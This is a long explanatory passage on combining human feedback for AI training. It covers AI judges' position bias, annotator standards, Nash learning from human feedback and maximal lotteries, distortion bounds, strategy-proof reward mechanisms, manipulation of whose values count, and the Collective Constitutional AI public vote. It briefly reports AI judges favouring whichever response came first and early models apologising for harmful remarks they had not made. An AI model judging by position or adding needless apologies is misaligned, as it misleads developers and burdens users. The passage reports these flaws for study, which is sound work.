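The order of responses matters too. Wu recalls a classic experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and took the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When *PRIMEAPE* showed AI judges the same two responses in both orders, they picked whichever came first both times in 15 per cent of cases, and whichever came second in 4 per cent. This bias is the easiest to deal with, because randomizing the order gives neither response an advantage and turns the bias into noise. Randomizing doesn't help with length or flattery, which are properties of the response itself.

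### Judging against a stated standard

Defenders of RLHF can object that annotators are making judgments rather than voting. Developers ask them which response is more helpful or more accurate, not which one they personally prefer. In this respect annotators are like examiners marking an essay, and when two examiners disagree, at least one may be wrong.

OpenAI's researchers wrote that in training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they were "aligning to our preferences" (quoted in Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). They wrote the annotators' instructions, answered questions about difficult cases, and generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Coyne calls this model extension, because annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. In his other two models, annotators either help to establish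 some fact (evidence) or give answers that count because they represent the public (authority).

Clear instructions do seem to help. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), told to concentrate on substance, mentioned style in only 5.9 per cent of their written reasons and flattery-related factors in 1.4 per cent. These reasons may not show what drove their choices, since Wu's participants wrote fluent reasons for choices they had not made. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides stronger evidence. Its reward models improved substantially when trained on verified comparisons made under clear guidelines. When the developers mixed in comparisons that reflected opposite preferences, the models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as formatting.

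The defence works when the standard determines the answer. Whether a program runs or a date is correct does not depend on what anyone wants. If 101 annotators each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. It is then correct to treat disagreement as noise, and nobody can fairly complain that the minority was outvoted. Because the developer sets the standard, the defence also does not need to assume that preferences are a sufficient basis for a collective decision.

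Averaging works much less well with a word like "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may apply their own reading consistently, and averaging their choices then amounts to a vote on what the word means. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that the aggregation method determines which of several reasonable readings the model learns. Anthropic's researchers deliberately let annotators interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", so the choices in HH-RLHF also depend on how each annotator read those terms.

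Hiring experts does not always remove the problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts disagreed about the safety of chatbot responses on mental health because they worked from different professional frameworks. Averaging their ratings could produce a standard that none of them holds.

Where the defence succeeds, annotators are only applying OpenAI's standard, so the resulting model reflects OpenAI's preferences, and the company can't also present it as aligned with humanity's. Coyne warns that developers who blur this distinction can appear to pass responsibility to annotators while keeping control. He recommends splitting the work by question. For example, a developer might ask specialists whether an answer is true and a representative sample of the public whether it is offensive. Outsiders can rarely check which approach a company has taken. *From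 Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis showing that after 2022 the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they had trained them.

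## Nash learning from human feedback

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed dropping the score and looking for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparison. A policy here is the set of probabilities a language model gives to its possible responses. One policy beats another if a random person, shown a response from each, is more likely than not to prefer the first policy's response.

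### Maximal lotteries

Germain Kreweras introduced the voting rule behind this idea, called maximal lotteries, in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. A lottery gives each option a probability of being chosen. A lottery is maximal if, when a random voter compares an option drawn from it with one drawn from any other lottery, the voter is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second.

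Suppose that of 100 people, 60 prefer response A to B, 65 prefer B to C and 70 prefer C to A. This can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent. For example, 30 people might rank A > B > C, 35 B > C > A, 30 C > A > B and five C > B > A. If a model always gives the same one of these responses, a majority would prefer one of the other two.

The maximal lottery is the solution to a game in which two players each secretly choose a response. A player's score is the number of people who prefer that player's response minus the number who prefer the opponent's.

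| First player's choice | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +20 | −40 |
| B | −20 | 0 | +30 |
| C | +40 | −30 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, since one player gains what the other loses. A player who always chooses the same response will lose to an opponent who notices, so the safe strategy is to randomise. The right probabilities are 1/3 for A, 4/9 for B and 2/9 for C. If the opponent plays A, the first player loses 20 with probability 4/9 and wins 40 with probability 2/9, so the average gain is zero. It is also zero against B and C.

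Because the game is the same for both players, neither can guarantee an average above zero, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each can guarantee zero. A strategy guarantees zero exactly when it is a lottery that no other lottery beats. When both players use such a lottery, neither can gain by changing strategy, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

In a three-way cycle like this, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the largest share because C beats A by the widest margin, and B is the only response that beats C.

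A reward model trained on the same people's preferences would score B and C equally, since each wins an average of 52.5 per cent of its comparisons, and would score A lowest. Strong training on those scores could then settle on either B or C by chance. If one person who preferred B to C changed their mind, C would score highest, but each share in the maximal lottery would move by less than two percentage points. B's share would rise slightly, even though B had lost a supporter.

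If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the five-voter example, where three people rank A first, any lottery that sometimes picks B or C loses to one that always picks A, so A gets all the weight and would still do so if C were removed. A reward model, which follows the Borda count, would score B highest. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same pattern of votes in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* to argue that RLHF fails to follow the majority.

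Adding exact copies of a response does not change the total weight that it and its copies receive, which avoids one of the problems with reward models. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can still affect the lottery, however close they are. In the cycle above, if 51 people preferred a reworded A to the original but judged both versions the same against every other response, the new version would receive the original's entire one-third weight. That would hardly matter to users if only the wording differed.

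### Training without a score

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. During training, the language model writes one response and an opponent writes another. In the main version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the original one. The language model's reward is the predicted probability that a person prefers its response to the opponent's. As in RLHF, a penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from the original model.

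Munos and colleagues proved that this process reaches the equilibrium in a simplified setting where the policy is a table of probabilities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues showed that the method approximates a maximal lottery over responses.

A preference model evaluates only the two responses it is given, so it depends less than a reward model on which responses developers happened to compare.

To test the method, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare their summaries with each other and with those of an RLHF model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that in controlled experiments their approach followed majorities, handled cycles and resisted irrelevant options more reliably than standard RLHF, as the theory predicts. But Nash learning trains a model to win comparisons, so a higher win rate does not establish that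 users are better off. If annotators favour padded or flattering responses, a policy that no other policy beats will produce them too.

### The same win rates, different utilities

Knowing every win rate exactly would still not be enough to tell which response gives people the most utility. Suppose that 20 of 100 students using the chatbot for advice on college applications badly need to hear about the Pell Grant. An answer that mentions it is worth 1 to each of them, and a shorter answer that omits it is worth 0. The other 80 slightly prefer the shorter answer, which is worth 0.109 to each of them, while the longer one is worth 0.

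Suppose also that students choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, each with their own utilities, and that a student with the strongest possible preference follows it 99 per cent of the time. The 20 choose the answer with the grant 99 per cent of the time and the 80 choose it about 38 per cent of the time, so that answer wins half its comparisons overall. The students' total utility is 20 if the answer mentions the grant and 8.7 if it doesn't.

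In the reverse case, 20 students strongly want the shorter answer and 80 slightly prefer the longer one. The win rate is again 50 per cent, but leaving out the grant gives the higher total. A developer who sees only which answer won each comparison cannot tell the two populations apart.

The problem would disappear if the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with its advantage in utility, because we could then infer differences in average utility from win rates. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability levels off as the advantage grows, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. A preference ten times as strong therefore cannot make someone ten times as likely to choose accordingly.

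### How much utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the result can be. They measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total utility a method achieves with limited information. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities.

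The size of the loss depends on how closely choices follow utilities, measured by a parameter we can call η. It is the logarithm of the odds that someone picks a response worth 1 to them over a response worth 0. If they do so 99 per cent of the time, η is the logarithm of 99, or about 4.6. With unlimited comparisons, Nash learning's distortion is

(η/2) × (e^η + 1) / (e^η − 1).

For RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model, Gölz and colleagues proved an upper limit equal to the square of this number.

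| How often people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | η | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The exact figure for RLHF is unknown, but for large η it is at least about η, or twice the figure for Nash learning. More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because errors carry information. People make fewer of them when they care more. If everybody always chose the response they preferred, the choices of a student who needed the grant would look the same as those of one who was mildly curious about it.

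Nash learning's figure comes from comparing weak preferences with strong ones. When η is 4.6, someone with the strongest possible preference picks one response 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent, a net advantage of 98 percentage points for one unit of utility. Very weak preferences produce an advantage of almost 230 points per unit. The same amount of utility can therefore count up to 2.34 times as much in comparisons when it comes from many people's weak preferences. The policy that Nash learning aims for does not lose on average to any other, including the one with the highest total utility. Even if its support comes entirely from weak preferences, it therefore provides at least 1/2.34 of that total.

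No method can guarantee more when each person makes one comparison. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues imagine a long list of responses, one of which a minority badly needs. Everyone else slightly prefers any other response, and the groups are balanced so that every pair of responses splits people evenly. The data therefore don't show which response is special, so any method will almost always fail to choose it. If people make several comparisons each, the proof still covers RLHF and Nash learning, but another method might do better.

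RLHF can do much worse when the original model limits what training can achieve. Suppose 97 people get a utility of 1 from response C, 0.2 from A and 0 from B, while three get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. With η at 4.6, B wins 3.94 per cent of its comparisons with C, and A wins 3.90 per cent. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, a reward model will score B slightly above A. If the original model also almost never writes C, training will mainly shift probability from A to B. Yet people prefer A to B 69 per cent of the time, and A's total utility is more than six times B's. In examples like this, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. Nash learning's guarantee still holds, measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the original model.

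A later paper by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, defends RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compared and those the original model tends to write. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Developers are therefore better protected if they collect comparisons of responses from the model being trained than if they reuse an old public dataset.

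Gölz and colleagues note that their results also apply to Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The site ranks models with the same Bradley–Terry calculation, so the top model may not give users the most utility on average.

### Asking for more than one comparison

Developers could collect more information from each person. One population might not care which of two styles a chatbot uses, while another might divide evenly between people who strongly prefer each. In both populations, each style wins half the time. But if each person compares the styles twice, people in the first population will repeat their choice only about half the time, while those in the second will nearly always repeat it.

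Halpern and colleagues describe two studies, one by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Luise Ge and colleagues, in which two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. Both assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as length or warmth, and that the data meet some further conditions. Repeating a question may not be enough. In both versions of the Pell Grant example, 31 per cent of students would choose the answer with the grant twice, so the repetition would not show which group felt strongly.

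In another study, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues have people pick the best of three responses. These choices can also reveal almost everything about how utilities vary, given a particular model of how people choose and further conditions. Federico Echenique and colleagues use the time people take to answer, which can indicate how strong a preference is if people decide faster when they care more. But an annotator may also be slow because a response is long or because they are interrupted.

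These methods still require comparing how much different people care. Gölz and colleagues assume that η is the same for everyone, so someone who nearly always picks the same response counts as caring more than someone who wavers. But the person who wavers may care just as much and be tired or careless. The inconsistent answers in the study of chatbot memory could come from weak preferences or from carelessness.

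### Chance, majorities and minorities

A lottery can give different answers to two people who ask the same question. This is an advantage for wedding toasts, because few couples want the same toast as their friends. It is harder to defend when deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit, because people in similar situations should get the same answer.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that when preferences form a cycle, spreading probability across the responses reflects the disagreement better than picking one arbitrarily. That is a good argument when several answers are acceptable. But if C in the first example were instructions for something dangerous, a user who asked ten times would have a 92 per cent chance of getting them at least once. Developers need fixed rules for such requests, regardless of the comparison results.

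When there is no cycle, the problem is usually the opposite, because the majority's choice always wins. In the wedding toast example, the funny toast beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so the maximal lottery always chooses it, whereas RLHF would favour the safe one. Nash learning avoids a bland toast here, but almost half the annotators get their least favourite every time.

Its guarantee about total utility does not protect these people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, then used held-out ratings to measure how well each method served six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The table gives each method's distortion for the group it served worst. A distortion of 1 means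 the group did as well as it would under the best single lottery for its members.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Separate lotteries based on group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the coffee test, Nash learning produced higher average satisfaction than random choice, but left its worst-served group worse off than random choice did. In the second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 role-played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Random choice did badly, partly because two of the answers were wrong. Both tests used fixed options instead of training a language model, and the second used no human ratings.

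The last method in the table learns one policy that gives people different lotteries depending on their groups. Brodkey and colleagues proved that it can match Nash learning's guarantee within every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is free to choose it, the distortion approaches 1. But the developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. If membership doesn't help predict what people want, the guarantee is no better than Nash learning's.

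Another way to protect minorities is to pick one person at random and give the response they like best. This would produce the funny toast 51 per cent of the time and the solemn one 49 per cent, but never the safe toast, which might have the highest total utility.

### Is total utility the right aim?

Distortion treats the highest total utility as the ideal, but this is contested. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them also favors the first response, which for two people scores 4, while the second scores 3. Gölz and colleagues accept that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a varied population.

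A ratio of total utilities also needs a meaningful zero. Adding the same positive amount to everyone's utility for every response would not change anyone's choices, but it would bring the ratio closer to 1. A distortion of 2.34 therefore depends on what counts as zero utility.

A developer who doubts that only total utility matters can also cap the harm to any person or group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise total utility under such a cap, again assuming that utility is a weighted sum of known features. The method needs estimates of each person's or group's preferences, which anonymous comparisons do not provide, and someone has to decide how much harm to allow.

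## Protecting AI training feedback against dishonest reports

Reward models and Nash learning both depend on annotators answering honestly, but an annotator who cares how a model behaves may be able to move it closer to what they want by exaggerating. Suppose five people say how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and the developer trains it with a reward that is highest at the average of their answers. If they honestly answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80, the average is 36. The person who wants 80 can raise it to 40 by answering 100.

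The others can exaggerate too. If the first three answer 0 and the last two answer 100, the average is still 40 and nobody can gain by changing their answer. But the developer now has only zeros and hundreds, and cannot tell from them what anyone wanted.

If the reward is instead highest at the median answer, honest reports give 30. The fifth person gains nothing by answering 100, because the median is still 30. They can move the median only by answering below 30, which takes it further from what they want. The others cannot gain by lying either, if each likes a result less the further it is from their favourite.

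The median is the same whether the fifth person wants 80 or 31. How much that matters depends on how people's losses grow with distance from their favourite, which their answers don't show. If each person's loss is the distance itself, the median does better, with a total loss of 90 against 96 for the average, but if the loss is the square of the distance, the average does better, with 2,920 against 3,100 for the median.

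### How one annotator can distort a reward

Reward models score many features at once, which lets annotators lie in other ways. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators, here called Ann and Bob. Ann cares only about brevity and Bob only about warmth. Response A is fairly brief and fairly warm, while response B is very brief and not warm at all. The developer adds up the values that Ann and Bob report for each response and trains the model to give the one with the higher total.

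| | Value to Ann | Value to Bob | Honest total | Ann's false report | Total if Ann lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Response B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ann falsely claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. B then wins, so Ann gets 0.75 instead of 0.5 and Bob gets nothing.

A single liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose nine out of ten annotators each gain 1 from an accurate answer. The tenth gains nothing from it, but gains 0.01 from a worse answer with emojis, which gives the other nine nothing. If he claims to gain 10 from the worse answer, it wins and total utility falls from 9 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one liar can cause an almost total loss like this under a published method for combining several people's rewards, even with unlimited data. The method caps how strong a preference anyone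 can report, but the cap does not help when everyone else's honest preferences are far below it.

Annotators who only compare responses can exaggerate too. Someone with a slight preference for one response might choose it 60 per cent of the time if they answer naturally. By choosing it every time, they make the preference look strong. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this benefits the annotator under ordinary RLHF if preferences are linear, meaning that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Whether this counts as lying is debatable, since the annotator does prefer that response.

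### Taking the median of separate estimates

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a learning method that uses medians. The developer uses each annotator's comparisons separately to estimate how much weight that annotator gives to each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, the developer also calculates the range of weights that fit each annotator's choices. The method then takes the median weight for each feature across annotators and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians those ranges allow.

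If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. With n comparisons per annotator and d features, the method is only approximately strategy-proof. The most an annotator can gain is, with high probability, roughly proportional to

κ × √(d/n),

where κ is larger if the annotator's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit.

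The proof assumes that preferences are linear and that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then sets a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. An annotator who likes warmth cannot turn a negative median positive by exaggerating how much they like it, just as the fifth person could not raise the median above 30. But the assumption that features are independent excludes cases like Ann and Bob's, where more brevity meant less warmth. Many disagreements about chatbots involve such trade-offs, for example between thoroughness and brevity.

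Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, without some restriction, no strategy-proof method for k annotators can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total utility. For example, a method that always follows one of ten annotators may choose a response worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, even when another response is worth almost 1 to all ten.

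With the restriction in place, they put an upper limit on the utility lost. One term of this limit shrinks as the number of annotators grows, but another is proportional to k√(d/n). If there were ten times as many annotators, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that second term from growing. In the Community Alignment data that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, 2,387 annotators made about 57 comparisons each, which is far too few for the limit to be useful.

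The limit also depends on the median approaching the average as the number of annotators grows. That happens if disagreement is symmetrical, but not if a minority cares much more than the majority. In the Pell Grant example, 20% of students assign a weight of 1 to mentioning the grant, and the other 80% assign −0.109. The average is about 0.11, but the median is −0.109 however many students take part. A model trained on the median would leave the grant out, even though mentioning it would give higher total utility.

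### Charging groups for their influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses payments instead. In its setting, several groups, such as hospitals or departments of a company, share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider trains the model to maximise the total reported value, weighted by group size, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Without payments, a group that values every response at least a little, but not all of them equally, can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite response.

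To prevent this, the provider charges each group for the loss it causes the others, as the Clarke tax does, and includes the training penalty in the calculation. Leaving that penalty aside, Ann pays nothing if she reports honestly, because Bob's favourite wins anyway. If she lies to get response B, Bob loses 0.5 and she has to pay 0.5, which leaves her with 0.25 instead of the 0.5 she would get by being honest.

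Reporting both its preferences and its size honestly is then a dominant strategy for each group, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. Even if the provider's measurement of each reward is off by up to ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences.

These guarantees depend on quasilinear utility. The provider must also put the groups' rewards on a common scale, for example by setting each group's highest reward at 1. In principle the choice of model does not reduce the total, but the groups lose what they pay. The method does not work for aims that are not sums, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

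Calculating the payments exactly takes one additional training run per group. The provider can avoid these runs by using versions of the model saved during the main run, but this no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Stopping the additional runs early preserves the guarantee, but the provider may have to pay some of the groups.

Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama 2 with two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones. In these tests, which also simulated the misreports, groups benefited from exaggerating their preferences until the charges made honesty the better strategy. The scheme seems better suited to clients who are buying a model than to annotators, who expect the developer to pay them.

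### Random dictatorship

Wojtowicz and colleagues asked which methods are strategy-proof without payments when preferences are linear and a model repeatedly chooses between two options. Any strategy-proof method must in effect offer each person a menu of outcomes that depends only on the other people's reports, and then give that person their favourite from it.

One way to protect against dishonest reports is to turn each person's report into a vote on every choice the model will face. Only the direction of a preference counts, so exaggerating achieves nothing. The developer could follow the majority on each choice, or use a random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. If people could have any preferences at all, random dictatorship would be the only kind of strategy-proof method that also respects unanimous wishes. When preferences are linear, other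 methods also meet both conditions, including majority vote.

The developer can use a single language model instead of holding a lottery for every question. Because the model's answers are already partly random, it can give each person the same expected utility as the lottery, or as close to it as the developer likes.

If the training comparisons resemble the choices the model will face, ordinary RLHF gives everyone the same expected utility as copying a randomly chosen annotator on each question. If annotators also always picked the response they preferred, they could not exaggerate their preferences any further, so RLHF would be strategy-proof. These results apply only to a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities it has learned. If training instead pushes the model towards the highest-scoring of many responses, an annotator may gain by ranking a close rival to their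 favourite last, as under the Borda count.

Random dictatorship is exactly strategy-proof if the features capture everything people care about and the developer knows which questions the model will face, but it ignores how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, the model would mention the grant 20 per cent of the time, giving an expected total utility of 11.0. Always mentioning the grant would give 20, and even tossing a coin would give 14.4. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure utility as the improvement on a coin toss, and prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible improvement.

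It did better on preferences estimated from real choices about kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. There it lost only a limited share of the best total, and it lost less where people agreed more. With the chatbot data, some annotators were still worse off than with a coin toss.

### Do annotators misreport on purpose?

There is little direct evidence that annotators or organised groups misreport strategically to steer a model. The case for these mechanisms rests mainly on theorems and simulations. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem in the field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that annotators may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated.

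Most paid annotators probably have little reason to manipulate the result. They may never use the model, and one person among 2,387 has hardly any influence. A political campaign that can mobilise thousands of users has a stronger motive, as does a company that wants chatbots to recommend its products. Developers who train on ratings from the public are therefore more exposed to manipulation than those who hire their annotators.

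*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that most research on annotators' incentives assumes contracted professionals. It proposes using differences in performance between models to filter and weight ratings from unvetted users. A user who often prefers the weaker model's answers may be careless, but may also just have unusual tastes.

Careless and unstable answers are much better documented than strategic ones. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, average harm ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. But checking for consistency would not catch a strategic annotator who always favours the same political side, because that person will give the same answers a month later and appear to have a genuine preference. Removing inconsistent annotators even gives more influence to those who exaggerate consistently.

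Developers can also pay people to be careful. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer offers a bonus to annotators who check an AI's output, and audits some of their work. If effort e costs an annotator e²/2, the chance of an audit is ρ and the bonus is b, the annotator's best choice is e = ρb. In simulations, the scheme still produced some effort when annotators responded only 25 to 75 per cent as strongly as assumed. Audits do not work for questions of taste, because these have no right answer for the auditor to check against.

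Peer prediction, an older approach described in the economics survey, pays each person according to how their answer compares with other people's, so it does not require a known right answer. These payments can make honesty the best choice for someone who mainly wants money, but an activist may care more about the model. Even a strategy-proof method would not guarantee honesty, since some applicants to Israeli psychology programmes misreported their preferences when telling the truth was their best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention another line of research, on training methods that tolerate a certain share of corrupted comparisons and so do not depend on annotators responding to incentives.

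### Changing who counts or what people want

A strategy-proof rule cannot stop someone from changing the result in ways that require no lying. In the first example, the median was 30. Recruiting two more people who want 80 raises it to 40, as does excluding the two people who want 10 and 20, or persuading the person who wants 30 to want 60 instead.

In his full paper for GCRI, Baum argues that social choice theorists have focused on dishonest voting and neglected other kinds of manipulation. The designers of an AI system can give a say only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or combine the answers in a way that favours one side, as politicians do when they gerrymander districts. Outsiders can keep rivals from taking part, or change what people value through persuasion, propaganda or forced assimilation.

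In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI that follows the combined values of everyone alive. A rival country then kills the first country's population, so the AI follows the killers' values. Past violence can have a similar effect. Baum says Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on non-human life and future generations, so an AI that combined everyone's values might give both more weight if colonisers had not killed so many of them.

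Some influence of this kind is welcome. Ethics teachers change what their students value, and campaigners for women's suffrage changed who could vote. Baum considers three ways to judge whether an influence is good: whether an existing collective decision supports it, whether it improves the rules on who counts and how, and whether it is good according to an independent moral theory.

The first two standards can fail to condemn even murder. If only living adults count, killing people does not break the rule, because the dead no longer count. A dictatorship may have no collectively chosen law against killing. That leaves only a moral standard independent of the combined preferences. A vote on which influences are legitimate would not solve the problem, because its result would depend on who could vote and what others had persuaded them to want.

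The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale when a developer recruits annotators. OpenAI turned away applicants who often disagreed with its researchers, which changed whose preferences counted. That may have been reasonable for a company applying its own standard, but we can't tell from the resulting comparisons, because they leave out the people it rejected.

Baum suggests that an AI could mainly maximise people's experienced well-being, and follow their combined values only when doing so would not significantly reduce that well-being. This would limit the damage from a manipulated vote, but designers would still have to choose the standard and decide what counts as a significant reduction. Baum accepts that other ethical frameworks can also be manipulated. He warns that developers could use a biased process for combining people's values to make their own choices look legitimate, as authoritarian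 governments do with sham elections.

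## Writing an AI's principles by public vote

Developers can ask people what rules a model should follow, instead of which of two responses they prefer. Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, can use their answers because it relies on a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a second model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices replace annotators' judgments about which response is less harmful, though people still judge helpfulness.

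Anthropic's employees wrote the original constitution for its chatbot, Claude. In 2023 the company and an outside organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly a thousand Americans to produce another. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they ran the process and trained a model on the result.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

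A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast an average of 34 votes each, and moderators then cut the list to 275.

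Polis sorts people into opinion groups by placing those who vote alike close together on a map and dividing the map into clusters. It found two groups, which had 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. The researchers then gave each statement s a score called group-aware consensus (GAC):

GAC(s) = P(agree with s in group A) × P(agree with s in group B).

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees, so a "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree". With more groups, the formula multiplies together one probability per group.

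The researchers ended up accepting statements that scored at least 0.723. The table shows how this works for two invented statements.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | GAC | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 | No |
| Y | 76% | 96% | 83% | 0.73 | Yes |

More people agree with statement X, but only statement Y is included. Either group can block a statement that the other supports, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to call the process a kind of majority rule. Each person in the smaller group also has nearly twice as much influence on the score as each person in the larger group. But the formula gives no such protection to a minority whose members are spread across both groups, as wheelchair users might be.

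The number of groups also affects the scores. Suppose one statement has 80 per cent support in group A and 95 per cent in group B, while another has 95 per cent in A and 82 per cent in B. The second scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.76. If the software split group B into two groups with identical views, group B's support would count twice, and the first statement would win by 0.72 to 0.64 even though no one had changed their vote.

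After scoring the statements, the researchers merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions to the grader. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

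### How the two models compared

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The Elo scores in the table come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred. Elo, a rating system best known from chess, turns win rates into points.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
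|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0 | 22 |

A lead of 22 points means winning about 53 per cent of the time, so people saw little difference in harmlessness. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just significant, and Anthropic's earlier blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), reported no significant difference.

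The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The overall difference was small, but the improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

The public model's answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, probably because the model more often declined to give an opinion. People can hold strong views and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, so this does not mean the process failed.

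Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow particular principles. Training choices other than the constitution also affected behaviour. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for harmful remarks they had not made, until the team gave the harmlessness data less weight.

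### What the organisers decided

The organisers chose the sample, the seed statements and the moderation criteria before anyone voted. After the vote, they set the cut-off and merged the statements, again without asking the voters. Each of these decisions bears on at least one of the six assumptions.

| Decision | What the organisers chose | Assumptions it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | US adults who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it | Fixed set of voters |
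| Seed statements | 21 examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution | Settled preferences, fixed set of options |
| Moderation | Removing duplicates and hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or infeasible statements | Fixed set of options, truthful reports, sufficiency of preferences |
| Cut-off | As many distinct ideas as in Anthropic's constitution | Sufficiency of preferences |
| Merging | Combining statements that expressed similar ideas | Settled preferences, comparability between people |

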